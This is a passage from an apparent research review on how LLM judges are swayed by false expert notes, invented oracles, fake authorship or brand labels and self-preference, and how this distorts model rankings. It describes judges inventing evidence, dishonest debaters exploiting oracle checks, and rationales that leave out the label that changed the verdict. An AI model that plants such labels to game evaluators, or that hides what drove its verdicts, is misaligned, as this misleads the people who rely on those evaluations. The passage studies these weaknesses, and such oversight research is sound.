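The two Claude models usually still worked out the correct answer when the note changed their verdict. Brown and colleagues used a panel of three models to compare each overturned verdict with the same judge's run without the note. In 67% of these cases for Sonnet and 75% for Opus, the judge investigated much as it had without the note and stated the correct conclusion in its own words, but then gave the verdict in the note. The other two judges were more likely to stop investigating early or invent evidence for the expert's view. The panel's tie-breaker, Opus 4.7, was also one of the judges under study, so the comparison with human labels that Brown and colleagues included matters more than usual.

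The Claude judges gave up correct verdicts slightly more often on items they investigated for more turns, with correlations of about 0.2. The open models gave up correct verdicts less often when they took more turns. Difficult items may both take longer and leave a judge less sure of its answer, so the Claude correlations don't show that checking makes a judge more deferential.

A claim about what most people prefer is another kind of outside verdict, and LLM judges have become better at ignoring it. Lukassen and colleagues added a sentence claiming that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse answer. None of the five LLM judges from 2026 met their criterion for bias, which requires clear evidence that the claim changes at least 5 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. Five of the eight typed models met it. Two of those five, both built on Qwen3.8-27B, changed 26 and 27 verdicts in 100 beyond chance,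 compared with 6 for Qwen3.8-27B itself.

The contrast with Brown and colleagues' results might mean that judges trust experts more than crowds. But the two experiments also used different judges and tasks. A fair comparison would attribute the same verdict on the same item first to an expert and then to a majority.

### Counsel who misstate the record

Brown and colleagues' judges did not read a debate. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a pipeline with pro and con agents because its judge reads arguments from opposing lawyers. However, these arguments are excerpts from real hearings rather than text written by other models.

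The experiment used 120 U.S. Supreme Court cases. A model playing the judge received the case record and excerpts from both sides' oral arguments, then wrote a ruling. Xie and colleagues changed one procedural fact in one side's excerpts, most often the lower court's decision. When they changed that decision, the lawyer was in effect reporting an outside verdict that no court had given. The record still contained the correct fact, and the judge could open it at any time. Each case ran twice, once with the error on each side.

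Across eight models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge repeated the false fact as true in only 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%). Three models accounted for 81 of the 111. The true rate may be lower, because the automatic scorer flagged 15 such rulings in the sample that human annotators checked, and the annotators agreed with only 5.

Judges seldom pointed out the error, though. They corrected it in 9% of rulings when the prompt gave only a role and a task, and in 25% when it also listed a judge's duties, such as evaluating arguments by the evidence in the record. Claude Opus 5 corrected the lawyer much more often than the other judges did, in 53% of rulings without the list and 84% with it.

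The LLM judges may have remembered what the lower court decided instead of checking the record, since the cases are public and often well known. The experiment also measured only whether the error appeared in the ruling, not whether it affected who won.

In the same benchmark, agents resisted authority less when they had to judge quality rather than check a fact. One agent acted as a program chair deciding whether to accept a scientific paper. It received the paper, the reviews, the authors' reply and a recommendation from another agent, the area chair. In one test, most reviews were vague and argued against the paper's real-life decision. The program chair followed the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases, and still did so in 891 of 939 when instructed to decide independently and override recommendations based only on a vote count.

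Both agents read the same material, so they might often have agreed anyway. But a program chair that nearly always agrees adds little protection against a bad recommendation.

The stress tips are more like the paper decisions than the court cases. A judge can look up what a lower court decided, but no record shows which list is better, so a claim that an expert prefers Answer 2 is hard to refute.

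### What a real oracle did to a debate

The closest available test of an oracle in a two-sided debate uses a real oracle rather than an invented one. In the LessWrong post *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, an honest and a dishonest debater argued about questions set in three fictional worlds. The debaters had a page-long description of each world. The judge didn't, but it could ask an oracle with access to the description a limited number of yes-or-no questions.

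Access to the oracle consistently made the judges worse. The dishonest debater won up to 7.5 percentage points more often than when the judge could ask nothing. The author read debates that the judge had got right without the oracle and wrong with it, and found two main causes:

1. The judge asked about something the honest debater had said that was true or roughly true, and the oracle wrongly returned "false". This undermined the honest debater's case.
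2. The judge asked about something the dishonest debater had said that was true but irrelevant. The oracle correctly confirmed it, and the judge ruled for the dishonest debater.

The second cause is a problem even with a perfect oracle. Suppose the advocate for Answer 2 says that muscle relaxation can reduce stress, and an oracle confirms it. The judge may treat the confirmation as support for everything the advocate has argued, even though it doesn't make Answer 2 the better list.

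An invented oracle could skip this step and name the winner. Brown and colleagues found that confident assertions from credible sources had the most influence, which suggests that a claim of certain knowledge would sway a judge at least as much as their expert note. But a judge might find an all-knowing source less believable than an ordinary expert, and only an experiment could settle the question.

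Such an experiment could use the same saved transcript each time and change which answer the oracle chooses. A placebo version could mention an oracle but not its choice. Experimenters could also move the line about the oracle from the judge's instructions to an advocate's argument, since the effect of Brown and colleagues' note depended heavily on its position. No published study seems to have done this, with or without labels claiming that one answer came from a stronger model.

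False oracles can also arise by accident. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) warns against giving an LLM judge final authority over a system that improves itself through thousands of trials, because the system will find the judge's errors and build on them. If a developer stores such a judge's verdicts as the correct answers and shows them to a second judge, the second judge receives fallible opinions labeled as the truth.

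### When a judge should defer

Following an authority is sometimes the right decision. Suppose a judge is 70% sure that Answer A is better than Answer B, then learns that an oracle chose B. The oracle is right 95% of the time, whichever answer is better. If B is better, the oracle chooses it with probability 0.95, and if A is better, it chooses B by mistake with probability 0.05. By Bayes' rule, the probability that B is better is then

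$$P(B \mid \text{oracle chose } B) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.95}{0.30 \times 0.95 + 0.70 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.285}{0.320} \approx 0.89$$

If the claim is genuine, the judge should switch to B.

Now suppose that someone may have made the claim up. Let $f$ be the probability of fabrication before the judge reads which answer the claim names, and suppose that fabricated claims name either answer at random. A claim for B then appears with probability $0.95(1-f) + 0.5f$ if B is better, and $0.05(1-f) + 0.5f$ if A is better. The judge should be indifferent when the two possibilities are equally likely:

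$$0.30\,[0.95(1-f) + 0.5f] = 0.70\,[0.05(1-f) + 0.5f]$$

This simplifies to $0.25(1-f) = 0.20f$, so $f = 0.25/0.45$, or about 56%. Above that, the judge should keep A.

If the judge leans towards A, a claim for B is surprising and therefore more likely to be fabricated. At the 56% threshold, the fact that the claim names B raises the probability of fabrication to about 66%.

The same steps give a general formula. If the judge's confidence in A is $p$ and the authority's accuracy is $a$, both at least 50% and $a$ above 50%, the threshold is

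$$f^* = \frac{a - p}{a - 0.5}$$

If $p$ is greater than $a$, the judge should keep A even if the claim is sure to be genuine. The table shows how likely fabrication must be before the judge should ignore the claim.

| Judge's confidence in A | Authority right 80% of the time | Right 95% of the time | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 83% | 89% | 90% |
| 70% | 33% | 56% | 60% |
| 90% | Always keep A | 11% | 20% |
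| 99% | Always keep A | Always keep A | 2% |

Calling the source infallible matters much less than the judge's own confidence. For a judge that is 70% sure, the label raises the threshold only from 56% to 60%.

Assuming that invented oracles choose at random is also generous in a debate, because an advocate for B that invents an oracle will always have it choose B. This lowers the threshold for the 70% judge to about 38%. If whoever invents the claim knows the right answer and always names the wrong one, the threshold is about 26%.

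These figures depend on the judge being able to estimate the chance of fabrication, but it usually has little evidence except where the claim appears. Trusting the system prompt more than an advocate is reasonable when the developer is honest and the advocate's job is to win, so it makes some sense that Brown and colleagues' note had a stronger effect in the system prompt.

The database case is harder to defend. Suppose that counting all 200 rows makes a judge 99% sure that the run succeeded. A genuine note from an expert who is right 95% of the time should reduce that only to about 84%, so the judge should still pass the run.

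But a judge that ignored all such notes would also lose the benefit of the accurate ones. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, Sonnet 4.6 abandoned 18% of its correct verdicts when the note was false, but it also corrected 30% of its wrong ones when the note was right. Brown and colleagues attribute about a third of those corrections to better investigation and most of the rest to the judge simply agreeing with the note.

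Suppose these rates hold for a judge that is right 80% of the time, that its errors are unrelated to the reviewers', and that notes agreeing with it change nothing. If the reviewers are right a share $r$ of the time, their notes change its accuracy by

$$0.30 \times 0.20\,r - 0.18 \times 0.80\,(1-r)$$

Genuine notes would therefore help if the reviewers were right more than about 71% of the time. Invented notes with random pass or fail verdicts would lower the judge's accuracy by about 4 points.

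## False claims about which model wrote an answer

Someone could also sway a judge with a false claim about which model wrote an answer, for example by labeling one of the lists of stress tips "from a flagship model." The judge usually can't check who wrote the text. If the same model's answers get the label in every comparison, the judge's error can raise or lower that model's ranking.

### Four kinds of label

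Experiments on claimed authorship have used several kinds of label, and a result for one may not hold for another.

- **A tier label** claims that an answer came from a stronger or weaker class of model, such as "flagship" or "small".
- **A brand name**, such as Claude or GPT-5.6, may also suggest a tier, but only to a judge that knows the name.
- **A self or other label** tells the judge that it wrote the answer itself, or that another model did.
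- **A human or AI label** identifies the type of author without naming anyone.

These can overlap. "Claude" is only a brand name to a Gemini judge, but to a Claude judge it is also a self label.

### Claims that the author is a stronger model

No published experiment appears to have labeled two answers "flagship" and "small model" and then swapped the labels. The closest tests use names that imply a difference in strength, or labels that state the quality outright.

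*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) includes an early test of whether judges react differently to a known model name than to an anonymous alias, a tendency called compassion fade. Some prompts call the two systems "System Star" and "System Square", while others use the models' real names. Because those names are accurate, a judge that follows them may be using a fairly reliable hint, so the test can't show how often a false name would mislead it.

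In 439 pairs of answers, Lukassen and colleagues put a strong model's name on the worse answer and a weak model's name on the better one, for example GPT-5.6 and Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023. They instructed the judges in the prompt to ignore the names. Several of the eight typed decision models still favored the answer with the strong model's name. Across all the bias tests, the typed models were more biased than the LLM judges from 2026. Most cues mainly changed verdicts that the typed models had given with low confidence.

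This is close to a false tier claim, but GPT-5.6 and Llama-2-7B differ in age, fame and developer as well as strength. The test also changes both names at once, so it can't show whether judges reward the strong name, penalize the weak one, or both.

In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), LLM evaluators scored cyber defense strategies under different labels, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Labeling a weak strategy "optimal defender" raised its score by an average of 1.68 points. The same label added an average of 0.98 points to a good strategy, which may have had less room to rise. Calling the good strategy "poor" lowered its score by an average of 0.44 points, but the median change was zero. "Optimal" is a verdict on the strategy rather than a claim about its author, so this label is more like Brown and colleagues' false expert note than a tier label.

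Tapwal and colleagues used two labels, "LLM" for summaries by language models and "TradML" for summaries by older extractive systems, which build a summary from sentences in the source. These labels imply a difference between newer and older technology without naming a brand. Judges moved towards the labels in both their verdicts and their rationales, but they also reacted to the placebo badges, so part of the effect may come from attaching any official-looking label.

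None of these experiments put the label inside an advocate's argument, where it might have less influence than in the judge's own prompt.

### Swapping the names of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

The largest reported shifts come from brand names, in a small experiment. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 to write a 200-word blog post for each of ten titles. Each model then judged all 30 posts, including its own, under four conditions:

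1. The posts had no labels.
2. Every post had its true author's name.
3. ChatGPT's posts were labeled "Gemini", Gemini's "Claude" and Claude's "ChatGPT".
4. ChatGPT's posts were labeled "Claude", Gemini's "ChatGPT" and Claude's "Gemini".

Across the three labeled conditions, each model's posts appear under each name once, so a preference for a name can be separated from a preference for the writing.

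The table shows how often each judge chose its own post as the best of the three for a title. A judge with no preference would do so a third of the time.

| Judge | No label | True name | One false name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 50.0% | 44.7% | 25.8% ("Gemini") |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.3% | 11.3% | 51.4% ("Claude") |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7% | 60.0% | 18.5% ("Gemini") |

Each row covers the same ten posts, so differences in the writing can't explain the changes. Claude chose its own posts 60% of the time when they were labeled as Claude's and 18.5% of the time when they were labeled as Gemini's, a drop of 41.5 points. Saraf and colleagues report swings of up to 50 points. Ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness changed much less, by at most 12 points. Informativeness changed most and conciseness hardly at all.

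Accurate labels changed the results too. When the judges saw the true names, Claude never chose Gemini's posts, ChatGPT chose them 1.3% of the time, and Gemini itself mostly stopped choosing them. The "Claude" label generally raised scores, no matter which model wrote the post. When ChatGPT's posts were labeled "Claude", Gemini chose them 60.7% of the time.

Saraf and colleagues also conclude that under the first false assignment, the judges favored posts they took to be their own. The paper's examples don't support this. Gemini chose posts labeled "Claude" 51.4% of the time, and Claude chose posts labeled "ChatGPT" 54.2% of the time. In both cases, the judge had written the posts itself, but the label credited them to a competitor. A preference for its own writing, or for the competitor's name, would explain these results better.

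Ten titles are also too few for precise estimates, however many times the judges voted on each one.

### Who submitted the code

An informal 2026 experiment with more controls tested the effect of brand names in code review. It changed only the name of the AI agent that had supposedly submitted a piece of Python code and kept the code the same. Three open models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, had to choose between merging the code immediately and testing it first. In the main version, a test took three minutes and merging a bug meant losing two hours. The experiment used 63 items, each with a correct and a faulty version, and measured the probability that the reviewer gave to merging.

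The controls included no name, invented names, the phrase "an external assistant" and the reviewer's own name. They show that much of the reaction did not depend on reputation. In English, an invented name raised Qwen's probability of merging by 7.7 percentage points, compared with an average of 10.0 for the names of other models it recognized. Any name made gpt-oss less likely to merge. Even "an external assistant", which has no reputation, lowered its probability of merging by 20 points.

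The claimed brand still affected the reviewers' judgments. Attributing an answer to "Claude Opus 4.6" raised Qwen's probability by 18.9 points, and Qwen responded least favorably to names from its own family. The reviewer gpt-oss responded most favorably to OpenAI's names, which include its own, and least favorably to Gemma's. The Gemma names changed 34 of its 126 decisions from merging to testing. But the three reviewers ranked the brands differently, whereas all three of Saraf and colleagues' judges responded favorably to "Claude" and unfavorably to "Gemini".

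The results have several confounds. The reviewers' training data ended at different dates, so it included different model names. None of it could have included a model released in 2026, so Qwen was probably reacting to the brand in "Claude Opus 4.6" rather than to that version's record. An invented name also made Qwen slightly more cautious when the prompt was in Polish or Chinese. The reviewers ran with reasoning turned off, a single model wrote all the code, and a person checked only ten of the 63 items.

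### "Your own" and "another language model"

When a judge sees its own name, it is hard to separate its opinion of the brand from how it treats its own work. Chae, Kim and colleagues avoided this problem in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026) by telling judges only that something was "your own selection" or came from "another language model".

They also removed the models' writing style by having ten models choose from the same pool of 200 prewritten sentences, none written by the models. Each model made 30 selections of 20 story elements, such as an event or a character. The ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, including originality and coherence. The models' choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

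Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also scored Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to adjust for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge. After this adjustment, the judges favored their own selections by an average of 0.18 points. The average fell to 0.003 points when Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly everything similar scores, were excluded.

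Leaving out two judges after seeing their scores could bias the result. Chae and colleagues also ran the analysis with all ten judges, letting the preference vary by judge, and again found no significant average effect. But the preference varied considerably between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points, so some may still favor their own selections while others mark them down.

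In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues added labels that attributed each selection to the judge or to another model. For each judge, they found 40 pairs of selections, one made by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored almost equally when blind to the source. The judge then scored each selection separately, under the true label and again under the false one. Selections scored 0.43 points higher on average when labeled as the judge's own than when labeled as another model's. The true source had no significant effect on the scores.

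The table compares the labeled scores with each judge's blind scores.

| Judge | "Your own" | "Another language model" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
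| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

All ten judges gave higher scores to answers labeled as their own than to answers labeled as another model's. For six of them, the "self" label raised scores and the "other" label lowered them, compared with no label. Chae and colleagues had no placebo label, so the gap between the two labels is stronger evidence than either shift from the unlabeled score. Llama's scores fell under both labels, perhaps because of the added line itself.

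A self label can raise some scores and lower others. Chae and colleagues repeated the test with 90 research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a 10-point scale, the self label raised overall scores by 0.20 and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. Because the judges scored one item at a time in both experiments, it isn't clear how often these labels would change the winner of a direct comparison.

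### Self-preference without labels

Self-preference did not vanish in a blind test with complete answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors and then rank all eight answers to each. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each answer, the measure of self-preference was

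$$D = \bar r_{\text{others}} - r_{\text{own}}$$

where $r_{\text{own}}$ is the rank from the model that wrote the answer and $\bar r_{\text{others}}$ is the average rank from the other seven judges. If a model ranks its own answer second and the others rank it fifth on average, $D$ is 3. Because every judge ranks the same answer, a model doesn't get a high $D$ just for writing well. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors' answers, for example, but its $D$ was only 0.97 because the other judges also ranked it highly.

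All eight judges favored their own answers. The average $D$ was 1.22 places out of a possible seven, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest $D$, at 2.94. Removing the scoring criteria made little difference.

The two studies may disagree because their judges read different kinds of text. Chae and colleagues' selections contained no writing by the models, whereas the medical answers had the wording, structure and choice of detail of the models that wrote them. A model will probably favor the same details when it judges answers as when it writes them. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so their results can't show whether a judge overrated its own answers or the other seven underrated them.

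Ansari and colleagues then showed the judges every model's true name for 200 of the questions. The average $D$ fell from 1.24 to 1.15, so the names slightly weakened self-preference. After correction for multiple tests, the decrease was significant for only one judge, Claude Opus 5.

The names may have affected the ranking more than the small change in $D$ suggests, because $D$ only detects a name's effect if that effect differs between the model's own judge and the others. If all eight judges moved Claude Opus 5's answers up half a place because they recognized the name, both terms in $D$ would fall by half a place and $D$ would stay the same. The labels were also always true, so the results don't show how far a false name could have lifted a weaker model.

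### People, models and nationalities

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested the widest range of labels. They had o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral each write 50 statements on each of 24 controversial topics. All four models then rated how far they agreed with each of the 4,800 statements under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source. The others credited the statement to a person of unstated nationality, to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unnamed LLM, or to one of the four models by name.

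The human and AI labels had very small effects. Compared with naming no source, the label "an LLM" lowered average agreement by 0.85 points out of 100 for Mistral, 0.53 for Deepseek and 0.34 for Grok, and raised it by 0.6 for o3-mini. The label "a person" shifted each model's agreement slightly in the same direction as "an LLM" did. Marioriyad and colleagues found larger shifts with human and expert labels when judges compared two answers.

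Telling a model that it had written a statement usually made it agree with the statement less, except in the case of o3-mini. This is the opposite of Chae and colleagues' result. But the models were different, and agreement isn't the same as quality, since a judge can disagree with a well-argued statement.

Nationality had the largest effect. Crediting statements to "a person from China" lowered Deepseek's average agreement by 6.2 points over all topics and by 24.4 points on politics and international relations. Its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% when the author was "a person" to 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese author should be expected to support the Chinese government's position. Grok's agreement with a case for universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was described as "a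 person from the USA".

These individual cases are extreme. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a news article about the study, mentions a drop of up to 75%, which is also far from the average effect. The explanations are still useful because they show that a label can lead a model to judge whether a statement suits its supposed author, as well as the statement itself. A tier label could similarly lead a judge to distrust a sophisticated proof because it supposedly came from a small model, though these experiments didn't test that.

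### How a label changes a ranking

A ranking of models usually combines thousands of comparisons. A common method is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

The difference in strength is therefore the log-odds that $i$ wins. Multiplying it by $400/\ln 10$, or about 174, converts it to Elo points.

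If a label helps model $i$ by a fixed amount $\lambda$, the log-odds become $\theta_i - \theta_j + \lambda$. Suppose the label moves evenly matched answers from 50% wins to 60%. Then

$$\lambda = \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} \approx 0.405$$

which is worth about 70 Elo points.

Suppose Model A truly wins 55% of its comparisons with Model B, a lead of 0.201 in log-odds or about 35 Elo points. If B's answers always carry the label, A's log-odds fall to $0.201 - 0.405 = -0.204$, and A wins only about 45% of the time. The ranking then puts B about 35 points ahead, even though neither model's answers have changed.

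The same label has less effect when one model is much better.

| A's true win rate | A's true lead in Elo | A's win rate when B has the label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 40% |
| 55% | 35 | 45% |
| 60% | 70 | 50% |
| 70% | 147 | 61% |
| 80% | 241 | 73% |
| 90% | 382 | 86% |

The label reverses the order only if A truly wins less than 60% of the time. Leads that small are common when many models are similar. Suppose four models have true ratings of 1060, 1040, 1020 and 1000. If the lowest-rated model always has the label and the others never do, it gains 70 points on each of them and moves from last to first.

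A Bradley-Terry fit won't reveal this error, because a model of strength 1000 whose false label always adds 70 points has exactly the same win rates as a model of strength 1070 without a false label.

### Why rankings can survive biased judges

Rankings can still be accurate when the judges are biased. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) had LLM judges compare models' responses on five benchmarks with known answers, without showing the judges those answers. For each benchmark, they then compared the resulting Bradley-Terry ranking of 10 to 27 models with a ranking by accuracy.

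With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the two rankings disagreed on the order of only 6% to 9% of model pairs on four of the benchmarks. On the fifth, SimpleQA, they disagreed on 20%, which is still fairly good given that the judge could answer just 4.9% of those questions itself. When Remeli and Hardt instead asked the same judge to mark each answer right or wrong, the disagreement on SimpleQA rose to 38%.

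In about 58% of all comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't settle the verdict. Remeli and Hardt expected style to matter there, and added terms for it to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j + \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x})}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ contains features such as the answers' length, their formatting, and whether the model belongs to the judge's family, and $\mathbf{w}$ is how much the judge rewards each feature. Correcting for these biases changed the rankings only slightly.

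Rankings may have held up partly because a bias matters less when one answer is clearly better. Some models keep repeating themselves after giving their final answer, and judges dislike this. Remeli and Hardt added such repetition to one answer in each of 500 pairs from one benchmark. When both answers were right or both were wrong, adding it to the first answer cut that answer's win rate from 65% to 29%. When only one was right, the repetition had no significant effect.

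Repetition was also more common in wrong answers, so penalizing it tended to make the ranking more accurate. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) describes a related pattern in mathematics. When exactly one of two answers was right, judges were more accurate if the right answer came from the stronger model. The paper's conclusion is that judges prefer stronger models even without labels naming the model. Alternatively, questions that only the weaker model gets right may be unusual enough to mislead the judge as well. If judges do prefer stronger models, this exaggerates the gap between two models but keeps them in the right order.

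Remeli and Hardt also left out models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. They report that this had little effect on the results, but it removed some of the close contests that a bias could most easily reverse.

### Why a false label need not average out

Neither of these protections is certain to work against a false label. Remeli and Hardt's judges weren't told who wrote the answers, and their experiment didn't cover deliberate attempts to win comparisons. There is also no reason to expect false labels to favor accurate models, since anyone can put "flagship" on a weak model's answers.

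A label's effect could still fade when one answer is clearly better, as the effect of repetition did. Suppose the label affects only the 58% of comparisons that correctness doesn't settle, and lowers A's win rate there from 50% to 40%. A's overall win rate then falls by 5.8 points, from 55% to 49.2%. That is about half the effect in the earlier example, but still just enough to reverse the ranking.

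Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove this bias. If A is better but wins only 45% of comparisons because B has the label, the 95% interval after 100 comparisons runs from about 35% to 55%, so A might still be ahead. After 1,000, it runs from about 42% to 48%, which makes the wrong ranking look statistically secure.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, describe such a ranking as "more confidently wrong". They studied a different error, which is to treat all judges as equally good at telling models apart. In their simulations, the usual Bradley-Terry intervals missed the true strengths more often as the number of comparisons grew. Their solution gives each judge $k$ its own sensitivity $\gamma_k$:

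$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_k(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

This reduces the weight of judges that choose almost at random. But it has no term for the effect of a label, so if all the judges favor the same label, that effect will still count as strength.

Adding a label term to the formula helps only if different models carry the label in different comparisons. If B always has it, a strong B and a weak B with a helpful label could produce the same data. Remeli and Hardt's correction for self-preference has the same problem. With a single judge, a model belongs to the judge's family in every comparison or in none, so the comparisons alone can't show how much of its score comes from favoritism and how much from strength. The small effect of that correction is therefore weak evidence that self-preference does no harm. Their correction for style doesn't have this problem, because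 length and formatting vary from answer to answer.

When the label moves between A and B, its effect largely cancels out. If A has the label in half the comparisons, it wins about 65% of those and 45% of the rest. The average is 54.8%, close to the true 55%.

Using several judges would also cancel some of the effect if the judges preferred different brands. The reviewers in the code experiment had different preferences, but Saraf and colleagues' judges mostly agreed about "Claude" and "Gemini", so adding more judges like them would have repeated the error.

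Telling a judge which model wrote each answer can distort a ranking even when the labels are accurate. Suppose a flagship model has beaten a smaller one 70% of the time. Favoring the flagship when the better answer is unclear may then make the judge's individual verdicts more accurate. But a new version of the smaller model might write equally good answers. If the judge still adds the old gap to its log-odds because of the models' reputations, the flagship will keep winning 70% of the time, and the ranking won't show that the smaller model has caught up.

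## Why judges follow cues their explanations leave out

Suppose a label credits Answer 2 in the stress example to an expert, and the judge picks that answer, saying it is "more thorough". This sounds reasonable because Answer 2 is slightly longer. If the label moves to Answer 1 and the judge then picks Answer 1, praising it as concise, thoroughness can't be why it first picked Answer 2. Several processes could produce this behavior, and we would expect different results from each.

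### Four possible explanations

- **The label serves as evidence.** The judge treats "expert" as information about quality, as it reasonably might with a genuine expert. Labels should then matter most when the answers are hard to tell apart, and uninformative labels should have no effect. The judge would also have no obvious reason to leave the label out of its explanation.
- **The label anchors a first impression.** The judge forms an opinion from the label and reads the answers in that light. A later correction should then have little effect.
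- **Training taught the judge to defer.** The judge should then follow high-status labels even when it can check the answer for itself, and further training should strengthen or weaken the habit.
- **The judge decides first and justifies afterwards.** The rationale is then a case for the verdict, not a record of how the judge reached it. It should sound equally sensible whichever answer wins.

If a judge justifies its verdict after reaching it, that would explain why the rationale omits the label, but not why the label changed the verdict. This explanation could therefore be true alongside any of the other three.

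### Large shifts and silent rationales

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and colleagues tested whether labels for authorship and date sway GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. The models compared 100 pairs of factual explanations from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. They preferred texts labeled "human" to those labeled "LLM", and "LLM" to "unknown source". Their choices shifted in that order in all twelve comparisons among these three labels, by 3 to 22 percentage points. In the largest shift, Gemini chose the first story 83% of the time when it was labeled "human" and the second "LLM", and 61% when the labels were swapped.

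The paper's full ranking puts "expert" above "human", but this is based on one judge and one dataset. On the factual questions, GPT-4o shifted by 18 points between "expert" and "unknown", and by 7 between "human" and "unknown". The experiment never compared "expert" and "human" directly.

Dates had a larger effect on GPT-4o. It chose the first factual answer 72% of the time when that answer was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were reversed. Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its rationales.

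The 2026 follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits*, covered six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives results for the stories, with each shift in percentage points towards the newer, educated or human label. "Cited" is the acknowledgment rate, the share of rationales that mention the label.

| Judge | Date: shift | Cited | Education: shift | Cited | Human or LLM: shift | Cited |
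|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% | 7 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% | 45 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% | 25 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% | 25 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% | 11 | 0% |

Every acknowledgment rate in the table is well below the corresponding shift, so some rationales must have omitted a label that changed the verdict.

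On the factual questions, Qwen cited education in 76% of its rationales and the date in 57%, and Gemma cited them in 58% and 46%. The other four judges never cited the date and cited education in at most 7% of rationales. Qwen and Gemma still followed the date despite citing it, and their verdicts shifted by 32 and 37 points.

Gender and ethnicity labels had small, inconsistent effects, between −6 and +4 points for gender and between −3 and +8 for ethnicity. The labels that moved verdicts most were those that might plausibly indicate quality, which fits the idea that judges use labels as evidence. But developers may also have trained these models specifically to ignore gender and ethnicity.

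Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that nearly all kinds of label had more effect on stories, where quality is partly a matter of taste. Dates are an exception, since their tables show at least five of the six judges reacting more to dates on the factual questions than on the stories. This also fits the evidence explanation, because a 1950 account of a scientific topic is more likely to be out of date than a 1950 story is to be bad. By the same reasoning, Claude 3 Haiku's 71-point shift on stories is hard to defend.

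### What the prompts asked for

The prompts in both studies make it easy to leave the label out. The judge has to give its choice first and then "a brief explanation of why this response is better". A language model writes its reply in order, so the choice is already fixed when the explanation begins. The judge also has to explain only the answer's merits, not everything that influenced the choice, so it can follow the prompt perfectly without mentioning a label.

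The near-zero rates therefore show that these rationales are poor records of what moved the verdict, but they don't show that the judges were hiding anything. Researchers could investigate further by asking judges to explain before giving a verdict, or by asking them directly whether the label affected their choice, though the answer to the direct question might be another justification.

### Two summaries by the same model

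If one answer is better than the other, a judge's explanation may be partly right even when a label decided the verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal and colleagues reduced this problem by having the same model write both summaries of a document. They labeled one "LLM" and the other "TradML", for traditional machine learning. Two people checked 100 pairs; one called 94 of them ties and the other called 92 ties, so the content gave no systematic reason to prefer the summary labeled "LLM".

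Five small open models judged 1,000 pairs at temperature 0, under three prompts:

1. **Direct.** The judge gives a verdict and explains it in two to four sentences.
2. **Structured reasoning.** The judge has to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding.
3. **Proof-Before-Preference.** The judge writes notes on each criterion, with quotations, and can't change them afterwards. It then scores the summaries using only those notes, and the scores determine the ranking.

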